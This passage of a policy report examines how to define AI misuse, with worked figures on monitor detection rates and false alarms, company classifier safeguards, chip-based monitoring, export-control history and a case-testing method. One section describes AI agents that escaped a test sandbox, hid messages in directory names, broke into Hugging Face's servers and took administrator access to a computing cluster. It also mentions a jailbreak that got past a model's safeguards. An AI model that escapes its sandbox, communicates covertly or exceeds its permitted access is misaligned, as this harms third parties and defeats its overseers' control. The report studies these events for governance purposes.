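A hypothetical example shows how these gaps affect a regime's figures. Suppose people commit 1,000 abuses with a company's models in a year. Of these, 800 pass through a public product that the company monitors, and 200 occur in government deployments or internal use that nobody monitors. The monitor flags 60 percent of the 800, so it finds 480, or 48 percent of all the abuses.

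If the company excludes those 200 from its definition of misuse, it will report a detection rate of 60 percent. That rate will stay the same whether the unmonitored uses produce 200 abuses or 2,000.

The company could now improve the monitor, or it could let independent reviewers examine the unmonitored uses:

| Arrangement | Abuses found | Share of all 1,000 | Rate reported under the narrow definition |
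| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present monitor | 480 | 48% | 60% |
| Monitor that flags 75% | 600 | 60% | 75% |
| Present monitor, plus reviewers who find 30% of the other 200 | 540 | 54% | 60% |
| Perfect monitor, no reviewers | 800 | 80% | 100% |

The reviewers find 60 abuses that nobody would otherwise have discovered, but the reported rate doesn't change. A manager judged on that rate would always choose the better monitor.

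The manager would be right if every abuse counted equally, because the better monitor finds 120 more abuses and the reviewers find only 60. But some abuses affect far more people than others. The consultant in Mali was one user with one account, and his platform covered 25 million SIM cards. Suppose each abuse of the public product harms ten people and each of the others harms 1,000. The 1,000 abuses then harm 208,000 people, and the present monitor finds the cases that affect 4,800 of them, or about 2 percent. Improving the monitor would find cases that affect another 1,200 people, while the reviewers would find cases that affect 60,000. This comparison depends entirely on the invented severities, but a company that reports only a detection rate never has to consider severity.

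Downloaded models make the total even less certain. If people commit another 500 abuses with weights the company has published, the total rises to 1,500, and the 480 detected cases are only 32 percent of it. The company has no logs from which to estimate those additional abuses.

A company couldn't publish the true 48 percent either, because it doesn't know how many abuses it has missed. But it does know how much of its service it monitors, so it could publish the share of requests its classifiers screen, the share it keeps no records of, and the number of government deployments it can't inspect. It could also say whether anyone reviews its own executives' logs. A government customer might object to some of these details, but a total across all government customers would reveal very little about any one of them.

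If the definition included government and internal use, the company would have to report those 200 abuses as an unknown quantity and could no longer present 60 percent as its detection rate for all misuse. To detect more cases, the company would still need access to the logs, or an inspector who has it, and wider monitoring would also bring more false alarms.

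## Counting the costs of a broad definition

If a company broadens the definition of misuse that its monitor uses, the monitor will flag more people who have done nothing wrong. The company must then either have someone check those alerts or block people without checking. Precision, the share of alerts that are true cases of misuse, measures part of this problem.

### Why most alerts are false

Precision depends on how common true cases are, what share of them the monitor catches and how often it flags an innocent conversation:

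> precision = true cases caught ÷ (true cases caught + false alarms)

Suppose a monitor catches 90 percent of misuse and wrongly flags one innocent conversation in 10,000. In a test set where one conversation in ten is misuse, 99.9 percent of its alerts would be true. If only one conversation in 100,000 is misuse, about 8 percent would be true. The monitor's error rates are the same in both cases, but in the second there are so many innocent conversations that false alerts outnumber true ones.

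### Two definitions and 10 million conversations

Suppose a company handles 10 million conversations and has enough staff to review 2,000 alerts. A narrow definition of misuse covers only the 100 gravest cases, such as help with biological weapons. A broad definition also covers 9,900 lesser ones, such as fraud and harassment. A monitor using the broad definition makes more mistakes because lesser misuse looks more like ordinary use. For example, a fraudulent sales email closely resembles an honest one.

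| | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True cases | 100 | 10,000 |
| Share caught | 90% | 70% |
| True alerts | 90 | 7,000 |
| Share of innocent conversations flagged | 0.01% | 1% |
| False alarms | About 1,000 | About 99,900 |
| All alerts | About 1,090 | About 106,900 |
| Precision | 8% | 6.5% |
| Gravest cases found in 2,000 random reviews | 90 | About 1 |
| Lesser cases found in 2,000 random reviews | 0 | About 130 |

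The broad definition produces too many alerts to review, a problem that precision doesn't show because it is similar under both regimes. Reviewers can read every alert under the narrow definition but fewer than 2 percent of them under the broad one. The broad monitor flags 70 of the 100 gravest cases, but the alerts reviewers happen to pick include only about one of those 70.

The broad regime still finds more cases in total, about 131 against 90. A manager who counted cases without weighing them would prefer it.

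A broader definition would by itself raise precision, because it makes true cases more common. If the broad monitor could keep its false alarms at 0.01 percent, it would produce about 8,000 alerts, and 88 percent of them would be true. But 2,000 random reviews would still find only about 18 of the most serious cases. Random review is therefore a bad use of scarce staff under a broad definition, however good the monitor is.

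### Separate queues by severity

The company could keep the broad definition and run both monitors. Reviewers would first clear an urgent queue of alerts from the narrow monitor, which would take 1,090 reviews and find 90 of the gravest cases. They would spend the remaining 910 reviews on alerts picked at random from the broad monitor and find about 60 lesser cases. The total of about 150 is more than random review finds, although the number of lesser cases falls from 130 to 60.

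The 910 reviews also serve as a random sample. If 6.5 percent of them are true cases, the company can estimate with 95 percent confidence that the second queue contains about 5,200 to 8,600 true cases. It can't act on each one, but it can see whether fraud is increasing, and it could publish the estimate. A company that used only the narrow definition couldn't make this estimate.

This works only while the urgent queue stays short. If the narrow monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 0.01 to 0.1 percent, the urgent queue would grow to about 10,090 alerts, and reviewers would find only 18 of the gravest cases in their 2,000 reviews. People who care about a particular harm will also want it in the urgent queue, and they may be right. If the company puts political surveillance in the second queue, reviewers will look at fewer than 1 percent of the alerts about it.

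Anthropic already grades its automated responses in this way. Its model Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has classifiers that sort cybersecurity requests into four classes, Anthropic explains:

| Class | Examples | Intended response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
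| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but still block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding, managing patches, responding to incidents | Allow |

These classifiers don't cover fraud that involves no malware or other cyber element, though separate ones may block it. A blocked request usually goes to a less capable model, so a false alarm inconveniences the user less than a refusal would. OpenAI instead trained its GPT-6 Astra model so that it can refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

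Anthropic has also drafted a scale that rates jailbreaks from level 0 to level 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. The score depends on how much more the jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. Anthropic plans to begin countermeasures immediately for the most severe class. With such a scale, a company can record every jailbreak without treating each one as an emergency.

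### False alarms in deployed systems

Classifiers with a narrow target have low error rates. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested an Anthropic system, which targets weapons-related requests, on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations. The system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which Anthropic says was not statistically significant. At the same rate, 10 million conversations would produce 38,000 extra refusals.

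*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer version flagged only 0.05 percent of queries on live traffic in December 2025. A first check that used very little compute passed about 5.5 percent of the traffic to a more accurate but more compute-intensive classifier, which helped make the final decision. The fall from 0.38 to 0.05 percent probably overstates the benefit of the new design, because the researchers' own version of the older design flagged only 0.073 percent.

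The 0.05 percent is a flag rate, which counts true and false alarms together. It comes to 5,000 flags per 10 million queries. If 90 of those were true, as in the narrow example, precision would be 1.8 percent. Finding the real precision requires checking a sample of the flags.

Fable 5's broader classifiers interrupt people much more often. They cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. At launch, Anthropic said they triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, which could still be hundreds of thousands in every 10 million. A session can contain many queries, so this rate isn't directly comparable with the 0.05 percent, but the wider scope probably explains much of the difference. Anthropic also deliberately blocks some requests that it knows are likely to be benign, which it calls a safety margin.

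The best evidence of how much legitimate work a broad definition obstructs comes from biology. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, then rewrote the classifier's rules to allow specific benign uses, such as interpreting lab results. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85 percent in the company's own tests. So about six in seven of the earlier diversions may have been unnecessary by Anthropic's later standard. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but doesn't give a rate in the announcement. The classifier also still blocks professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology, so drug developers continue to bear much of the burden.

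Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards became broader after its launch. Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on the model, having learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and accepted that it would flag more harmless coding and debugging. Governments can push a company to broaden its safeguards even when the extra protection seems small.

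Some users are also billed for false alarms. By September 2026, Anthropic was charging for certain refused requests, even when Claude had produced no answer, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It did so only in the three categories with its lowest false-positive rates, but one of these was biology, so a biologist whom the classifier blocks by mistake can still be billed.

OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests. But the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult safety tests don't represent average traffic, so readers can't use those rates to estimate precision.

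Broad blocking may also affect the wrong people. Rescorla's working draft *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026) argues that safeguards on hosted models are only modestly effective, that sophisticated users can turn to open models instead, and that policymakers should concentrate on limiting the damage from misuse. This argument is weaker for abilities that only the best closed models have, and for careless or hurried users, as many of the state-linked users Anthropic caught seem to have been.

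### When the model was about to refuse anyway

A monitor may also flag a conversation in which the model is about to refuse. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 simulated transcripts of AI agents at work. In some of these, the agent refuses at the first harmful step, so it never does anything harmful. On most models, the monitors that judge an agent's actions still flagged 28 to 48 percent of these refusals, though they were limited to flagging at most 10 percent of ordinary harmless transcripts.

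Whether these are false alarms depends on the definition of misuse. Pramod and colleagues count them as false because the agent does no harm. A definition that covers attempts would count many of them as true, since the user asked for something harmful. An investigator might well want to see them. For example, the Iranian malware developer whom Claude refused nine times out of ten was clearly worth investigating. The definition should therefore say whether a refused request counts as misuse. A sensible compromise would be to record refused requests without interrupting the user, and to investigate only if the account keeps making them.

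The result may not carry over to real traffic, because a single language model wrote all the completions in the benchmark. The 10 percent limit would also be far too high in practice. If a monitor caught 94 percent of the 10,000 true cases in the broad example but flagged 10 percent of innocent conversations, it would produce about a million false alarms, and fewer than 1 percent of its alerts would be correct. Pramod and colleagues recognise that misuse is much rarer in real traffic than in a benchmark, and chose measures that don't depend on how common it is.

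### More power for whoever monitors

The company in the example could solve its review problem by hiring more than 50 times as many reviewers. They would then read 99,900 innocent conversations, some about illnesses or political opinions. This would reduce the first drawback of a broad definition but worsen a second, because whoever runs the monitor would learn more about everybody. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions".

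Reducing false alarms can also require more information about users. Anthropic uses "trust signals" from each account to block fewer legitimate requests. The classifiers on its Opus 5 and 5.5 models check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so they can react to words the user never typed. For its most capable models, Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, partly to identify false positives. It promises not to train models on this data, to log every time an employee looks at it, and to delete it after the 30 days in almost all cases.

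These promises should deter curious employees, but they would do less to stop a government with a court order. If a company's definition of misuse included "extremism", its list of flagged accounts would be very useful to a government agency that tracks the government's critics. The case for counting governments as misusers is stronger when they can also obtain the monitor's records.

Companies can abuse this power too, or at least use it without telling anyone. At launch, Fable 5 had hidden safeguards against requests related to developing advanced language models, a category that could include work by Anthropic's competitors. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic said it had hidden them because users can probe visible safeguards, while hidden ones can have narrower targets and very few false positives. It then called this "the wrong tradeoff" and promised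 to tell users whenever the safeguard applied. A low false-positive rate isn't enough to make monitoring acceptable, because people who don't know about a restriction can't complain when it is wrongly applied.

A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) objected to the restriction itself, arguing that concentrating such capabilities slows scientific progress. That objection is hard to dismiss if the company that sells a model also decides who may use it to build a rival, even when its safety reasons are sincere.

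### Monitoring built into chips

Governments could go further and monitor the hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes AI chips that could report their location, how much computing a training run used, or which other chips they connect to. Some chips could also require a current licence to work. The reports would help governments enforce export controls and check whether other countries are keeping an agreement.

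O'Gara and colleagues warn that a careless design could let governments increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activity. Licensing seems the most dangerous of these ideas, because a government could use it to switch off the chips of a company or university that had displeased it. A chip that only reports its location gives the government much less direct control.

Proposed protections include having chips report selected facts, such as the amount of computing, without revealing the data or the model. Rules would limit which outsiders may see this information and what they may do with it. The mechanisms should also apply only to the most advanced AI development. High-end data centre chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced in 2023, so this limit would exclude nearly all ordinary devices.

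The limit to advanced development is probably the best protection for individuals, as long as it lasts. But O'Gara and colleagues also want flexible mechanisms that policymakers can adapt to future risks, and a later government could use that flexibility to monitor far more people. A law could make this harder by listing the facts a chip may report and requiring a new vote to add another. It would help more if the chip were physically unable to report anything else.

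### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

The definition in one set of export controls alarmed people it was not meant to target. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that coordinate export controls, added rules on "intrusion software". European companies had been selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents, so the rules were meant to protect people from agencies much like the one in this report's running example.

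The definition of intrusion software covered software designed to avoid a computer's monitoring tools or defeat its protections, and then to extract or change data or alter how a program runs. States controlled products for creating, operating or delivering intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

Security researchers write similar code to prove that a flaw is real, and often share it with colleagues or software companies abroad. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rules in May 2015, researchers feared they would need an export licence each time they shared it. Google said it might have to apply for thousands of licences. The department didn't adopt the proposal, and the United States went back to the other members to renegotiate.

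By December 2017 the members had narrowed the wording on software and exempted technology shared for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". An American rule finally took effect in March 2022. It allows most cybersecurity exports without an individual licence, but sets stricter conditions for government customers in some countries.

The original definition described a technique that attackers and defenders both use. The amendments added the purpose as a criterion, and the American rule added who the customer was. Anthropic has had a similar problem with its cyber classifiers, since a penetration tester and a criminal may ask for the same thing. An export official can ask an applicant for documents, but a classifier has to decide within seconds, which is a good reason to verify professional users in advance.

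The broad wording had some success. In 2016 Italy withdrew the general export licence of Hacking Team, one of the spyware companies that had prompted the controls. But the narrower wording would probably have covered the company's products too, and researchers would have avoided years of uncertainty.

### What a narrow definition costs

False-alarm figures make narrow definitions look better than they are, because a company measures its errors against its own definition. The 0.05 percent flag rate, for example, doesn't show whether the classifier was designed to detect the right things. Anthropic had long blocked a narrow selection of requests about biological weapons. In June 2026 it said it was "no longer certain that blocking this narrow selection is enough", because well-resourced attackers might seek help with dangerous research and its models had become better at practical scientific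 work. In one test, its newest models did better than specialised models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus, and a monitor with perfect precision under the old definition would not have flagged a request for that kind of help.

The worked example also assumes that the narrow definition includes all the most serious cases. If it leaves some out, or if some happen in channels that nobody monitors, those cases won't appear among the misses.

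Lesser cases can also do more harm in total than grave ones. The broad definition includes 99 lesser cases for every grave one, so this happens if the average lesser case does more than about 1 percent as much harm as a grave one. That seems plausible if the lesser case is fraud and the grave one is a failed attempt to make a weapon, but not if the attempt succeeds.

People affected by a false alarm usually know about it and can complain, as biologists and programmers did about Fable 5. Victims of covert misuse often can't, so a company hears far more about the problems caused by a broad definition than about those caused by a narrow one. It could correct some of this bias by having reviewers regularly read a small random sample of conversations that no monitor flagged, with names removed, and record any serious harm they find, whether or not the definition covers it. Even a sample of 10,000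 from 10 million conversations would probably include none of the 100 gravest, but it would include about ten of the 10,000 that the broad definition covers.

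## Testing a draft definition against cases

A drafter can find many gaps and false alarms before a definition takes effect by applying the wording to specific cases. The test needs two careful readers and has six steps:

1. Collect cases that differ in who acts, what harm follows and who gave permission. Include some harmless ones.
2. Write down the facts of each case and the answer the definition ought to give.
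3. Have two readers separately mark each case as in scope, out of scope or unclear, and note the words that decided it.
4. Explain every disagreement, and every case that both readers found unclear.
5. Revise the wording, then mark all the cases again together with a few that the drafter had held back.
6. Set a date for the next review and list the events that would bring it forward.

Public collections such as the AI Incident Database, which gathers news reports about harm involving AI, are a good source of cases. But journalists rarely hear about covert abuse, so the drafter has to invent some cases too. Pairs of cases that differ in one fact are especially useful. If two cases describe the same surveillance but only one includes a contract that permits it, comparing the readers' marks shows whether permission matters.

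The drafter should write down the desired answer for each case before testing the definition, because people tend to defend whatever answer their wording produces. Readers should work from the text itself, because summaries leave things out. For example, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of SB 53 omits serious injuries from the severity floor.

Simple agreement rates can mislead when a definition excludes most cases. Suppose two readers each mark two of eight cases as in scope and six as out, and they agree on six of the eight. If they had placed those marks at random, they would have agreed on (2/8)² + (6/8)², or 62.5 percent, of cases on average. Their 75 percent agreement is only a third of the way from 62.5 percent to full agreement, a fraction known as Cohen's kappa. Kappa is very rough with so few cases, and the reasons for the disagreements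 are more useful.

### Eight cases

The first seven cases are invented, though the second closely follows the GTG-1002 espionage campaign.

- **Pathogen.** A science graduate with no laboratory experience gets expert-level instructions from a frontier model for making a pathogen that could kill thousands. He means to release it but hasn't made it yet.
- **Espionage.** A state-backed group uses an ordinary commercial account to attack about 30 organisations and steal their data.
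- **Surveillance.** A government agency uses a licensed model to turn lawfully bought location data into secret profiles of ten million residents. The vendor's contract permits this. No independent body has approved it.
- **Election.** The chief executive of an AI company uses an unreleased model to write and target messages under false names before a national election.
- **Frauds.** Unconnected criminals use one model to commit 400,000 frauds of $5,000 each, or $2 billion in total.
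- **Influence.** A foreign government's contractor uses a commercial account to run 300 fake commentators during a trade dispute. They reach five million people.
- **Researcher.** A security researcher uses a model to break into a server that she owns.
- **Hugging Face.** In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. No person told them to.

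### An actor-neutral draft, before and after

A first attempt at a definition that treats all users alike might read:

> Misuse means using an AI system to harm others, regardless of who the user is or who has permitted it. Harm means death or injury, loss through theft or fraud, a break-in to a computer system, surveillance of people for their political views, or secret interference in an election. A use is exempt if the people affected have consented or human rights law permits it.

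Two competent readers could easily disagree about four of the cases. The graduate has harmed nobody yet, and "to harm others" could describe either a purpose or a result. The agency profiles everybody, not only people with particular views, and lawyers disagree about when human rights law permits that. The fake commentators are active when there is no election. In the Hugging Face case, the user could be OpenAI, which ran the test, or nobody.

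A revised version deals with each of these problems:

> Misuse means that a person or organisation, including a developer or a public authority, uses an AI system in order to cause a listed harm to others, or knowing that the use will probably cause one. The listed harms are death or injury, loss through theft or fraud, breaking into a computer system, secretly tracking people's movements, contacts or opinions, and deceiving the public about who is behind a political message. Permission from the developer or under national law makes no difference. A use is exempt if everyone it would harm has consented, or if an independent body has approved it in advance for a purpose on a published list. Harm that nobody intended or expected is not misuse, but the developer must report it to [the office that handles losses of control].

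The exemption changes the most. A reader can check whether an independent body approved the surveillance, but would need a court to decide what human rights law permits.

### Five definitions applied

In the table, "in" means the definition covers conduct or risks of the case's kind and size. The SB 53 column uses the statute's definition of catastrophic risk and, for the Hugging Face case, also its definition of a reportable incident. The EU column covers the risks that signatories of the Code of Practice must assess. The Anthropic column uses the thresholds in the July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, applied as if Anthropic's models had been involved.

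| Case | SB 53 | EU Code | Anthropic's policy | Google DeepMind's definition | Revised draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pathogen | In: expert-level weapons help that puts over 50 lives at risk | In: CBRN is a specified risk | In: covers people with an undergraduate science degree | In: deliberate and against the developer's wishes | In: he acts in order to kill |
| Espionage | Out: no deaths, and no property damage near $1 billion | In: cyber offence is a specified risk | Out: no cyber threshold | In: no exception for states | In: a break-in |
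| Surveillance | Out: no death, injury or property damage | Unclear: signatories must consider rights, but weaker models could do this too | Out: no surveillance threshold | Out: the developer permits it | In: secret tracking without independent approval |
| Election | Out: no death, injury or property damage | In: harmful manipulation of a large population | Unclear: mentions the chief executive, but only for catastrophic harm | Unclear: he may speak for the developer | In: he hides who is behind the messages |
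| Frauds | Out: each is a separate incident far below the floor | Unclear: not a specified risk, but possibly a further one | Out: no fraud threshold | In: no minimum loss | In: no minimum loss |
| Influence | Out: no death, injury or property damage | In: harmful manipulation | Out: no manipulation threshold | In, if the account terms forbid it | In: hides who is behind the messages |
| Researcher | Out: no harm | Out: she attacks nobody else | Out: no cyber threshold | Out: she intends no harm | Out: she harms nobody else |
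| Hugging Face | Unclear: depends on deception and on how far the risk rose | In: cyber offence, and probably loss of control | Unclear: counts sabotage only if it makes a later global catastrophe likelier | Out: no person meant harm | Out: nobody intended or expected it |

Some of these readings are open to challenge. In the election case, the EU Code probably applies even though the model is unreleased, because the AI Act's exemption for purely internal use excludes models with systemic risk. Anthropic says its policy is about harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". One manipulated election might qualify in a nuclear-armed country but probably not in most others. The clause that mentions the chief executive also applies only once AI can automate research.

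The researcher's case is harmless, and all five definitions correctly leave it out. The other seven cases divide like this:

| Definition | In | Unclear | Out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| EU Code | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Anthropic's policy | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind's definition | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Revised draft | 6 | 0 | 1 |

A definition that excludes many cases isn't necessarily faulty. California's legislators wrote SB 53 to address catastrophes, and Anthropic covers surveillance and ordinary cyberattacks in its separate usage policy. The EU Code excludes the fewest cases of the four existing texts, but when a case is in scope, the developer only has to assess the risk, and no conduct is prohibited.

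Lawful surveillance is the only harmful case that none of the four existing texts clearly covers. This depends partly on the facts chosen, since Google DeepMind's definition could cover the case if a contract forbade the profiling.

The revised draft classifies six of the seven cases correctly, but this is weak evidence in its favour because the revisions fitted it to these cases. The held-back cases are a fairer test, and the draft would probably do worst on the harmless ones. Many advertising networks track people's movements and interests, often with consent that few people remember giving, so the draft might count much of online advertising as misuse. It might also misclassify military uses, because an army could not wait for approval in the middle of a battle. The draft sets no minimum severity, so a $50 fraud counts as misuse, and a company that used the draft for monitoring would need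 separate queues for serious and less serious cases.

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents attacked Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a very difficult hacking test. They were taking the test with reduced safeguards and no permitted internet access. Some got online through a flaw in an internal service that fetched software, and they shared discoveries on an improvised message board. Between 10 and 13 July, they used exposed credentials and previously unknown flaws to run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtain a limited amount of private data. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local.

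Readers disagree about whether SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident required OpenAI to report this. The only kind of incident that could apply is a model deceiving its developer, because the others require death, injury or catastrophic damage. The deception must be used to get around controls or monitoring, happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and show a materially greater catastrophic risk.

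Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined these three conditions and found it uncertain whether each was met. They thought the last would be the hardest to meet, because the break-in caused limited financial harm and no injuries. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* was more definite, reporting that the law "expressly excludes" this kind of evaluation. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state office that receives the reports, told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

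Arnold and Llerena's reading of the evaluation clause seems better than KQED's, because "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer, while OpenAI had designed its test to bring out hacking. KQED also overlooks the clause on deception when it describes the law as covering only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm.

A reader's reason for their answer determines what to amend. If the evaluation clause excludes the break-in, legislators could fix it by changing a few words. If the agents' behaviour doesn't show enough catastrophic risk, legislators would have to lower the risk requirement, and the definition would then cover many more incidents.

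More evidence has also become public since these readers gave their answers. In July, Arnold and Llerena noted that public reporting didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. On 26 August, 16 days after the hearing, OpenAI published a fuller account. It reported that agents encoded messages in directory names and that one agent reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". This makes deception somewhat easier to argue, but the agents may have used directory names only because they had no other way to communicate. A reader should mark the case again, though it would still be unclear.

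Arnold and Llerena identify a deeper problem with this kind of trigger. A regulator often can't tell whether a model deceived anyone, or whether the risk rose, until somebody has investigated. The report is supposed to supply that information, but under SB 53 the developer needs it to determine whether it has to report. They propose basing reporting on what would change the government's or the public's understanding of the risk, such as an unexpected event or a security failure, and keeping narrow triggers for more burdensome duties.

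The break-in could reasonably be called misuse. Hugging Face had to deal with an intruder whatever anyone intended, and OpenAI had some warning. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents post messages and reach the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant that activity was. A definition that covered recklessness, meaning taking an unjustified risk, might therefore include OpenAI's decision to resume the tests.

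The stronger argument is for excluding the case from misuse but requiring a report. Remedies for misuse, such as banning a user or training the model to refuse his requests, don't help when no user asked for the attack. Treating an accident like a crime would also give developers a reason to keep quiet. Under Google DeepMind's scheme, the case counts as misalignment, or as a mistake if the agents didn't understand that they were causing harm. The revised draft also excludes it from misuse and names an office to receive the report. California has no such provision, so the public learned of OpenAI's role because the company disclosed it. OpenAI has since asked the state for a tougher law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

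### How outsiders grade frameworks

Outsiders can also test company policies against a fixed list of requirements. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve developers' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Frameworks are scored from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, and get 0 if they don't mention the subject. Phrases such as "we may consider" score lower than firm commitments.

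The table gives each framework's overall score and two of the scores most relevant to scope.

| Developer | Overall | Identifying risks | Justifying exclusions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 50% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 25% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 0% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 0% |
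| Nvidia | 16% | 14% | 10% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 10% |

A framework that combined the best answer on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median of 18 percent, so companies could improve a lot by copying each other. But copying would do little to improve how they look for previously unknown kinds of risk before release, because nine of the twelve frameworks scored zero on this and none of the other three scored above 10 percent.

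The scores have several limits. Stelling and colleagues graded what companies promise, not what they do. They checked whether each commitment exists but didn't judge its quality, so a company that sets its thresholds far too high can still score well for having them. They disclose that SaferAI, their employer at the time, helped write the framework of G42, which came third. They graded the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since rewritten.

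Unlike the two-reader test, their process had reviewers work from existing scores. One researcher first scored three of the headings and another scored governance, then two more reviewed everything and the team discussed the scores until few disagreements remained. This is a sensible way to produce consistent grades, but it is less good at finding ambiguous wording, because reviewers who have seen a score may accept it without noticing that they would have read the text differently. The team partly makes up for this by publishing the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores.

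None of the 65 criteria measures whose conduct a framework covers, though two come close. One is whether companies justify excluding kinds of risk, such as cyberattacks and manipulation, but it doesn't apply to excluded actors. The other is whether testers work as hard to bring out a model's abilities as potential threat actors would, but the company decides who those actors are. A company could leave government customers and its own executives out of its framework and still get full marks on both. An extra criterion could be whether each company lists who might misuse its models, including those two groups, and says who checks each one.

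### Signs that a definition is failing

A threshold is most suspect when it changes as models approach it. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the company dropped them from the final version of August 2025. Grok 4, released the month before, had already exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research used to give doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. The company's September 2025 revision replaced that wording with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Stelling and colleagues accept that such changes can reflect learning, but outsiders can't tell whether they do unless companies publish their reasons. A company could largely settle the question by applying both the old and the new wording to its latest model and publishing both results.

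Google DeepMind links its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms, and eight of the twelve developers scored 10 percent or less for numerical thresholds. A definition can be specific without numbers. Meta's framework names the outcomes Meta wants to prevent, including widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams, so two readers who disagreed would at least be discussing the same outcomes.

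Another warning sign is a baseline that shifts when other companies release models. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so a rival's release can take Meta's model out of scope. Readers can detect this by applying the definition to the same case twice, once with a rival model on the market and once without.

Exclusions that no report discloses are the hardest for outsiders to find. Five of the twelve developers scored zero for explaining which risks they leave out. California's SB 53 exempts incident reports and reports on the risks of internal use from the state's public records law. There are good security reasons for this, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer had no incidents or had several that it judged out of scope. According to The Next Web, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts soon after OpenAI did, and none of these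 triggered the law. A developer could publish how many events it reviewed and excluded, and which part of the definition excluded each one, without describing the events.

An investigation can also leave things out without disclosing it, though in the Hugging Face case the limits are public. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent left the first message on 12 May, and agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI computing cluster on 19 July. Both dates fall outside that week, so readers have to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of how the behaviour began and ended.

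A definition can also fail because nobody has to review it. California's yearly review, for example, doesn't cover the meaning of "catastrophic risk", so the break-in doesn't automatically lead to a review of the definition that may have excluded it. A drafter could require a review every year, and within 60 days of any serious event that a reader marked as unclear or out of scope. A change in a threshold's wording should trigger the same review, as should a new kind of deployment that existing monitors can't detect. The readers should then mark the old cases again as well as the new one, because wording that fixes one case often changes the answer to another.
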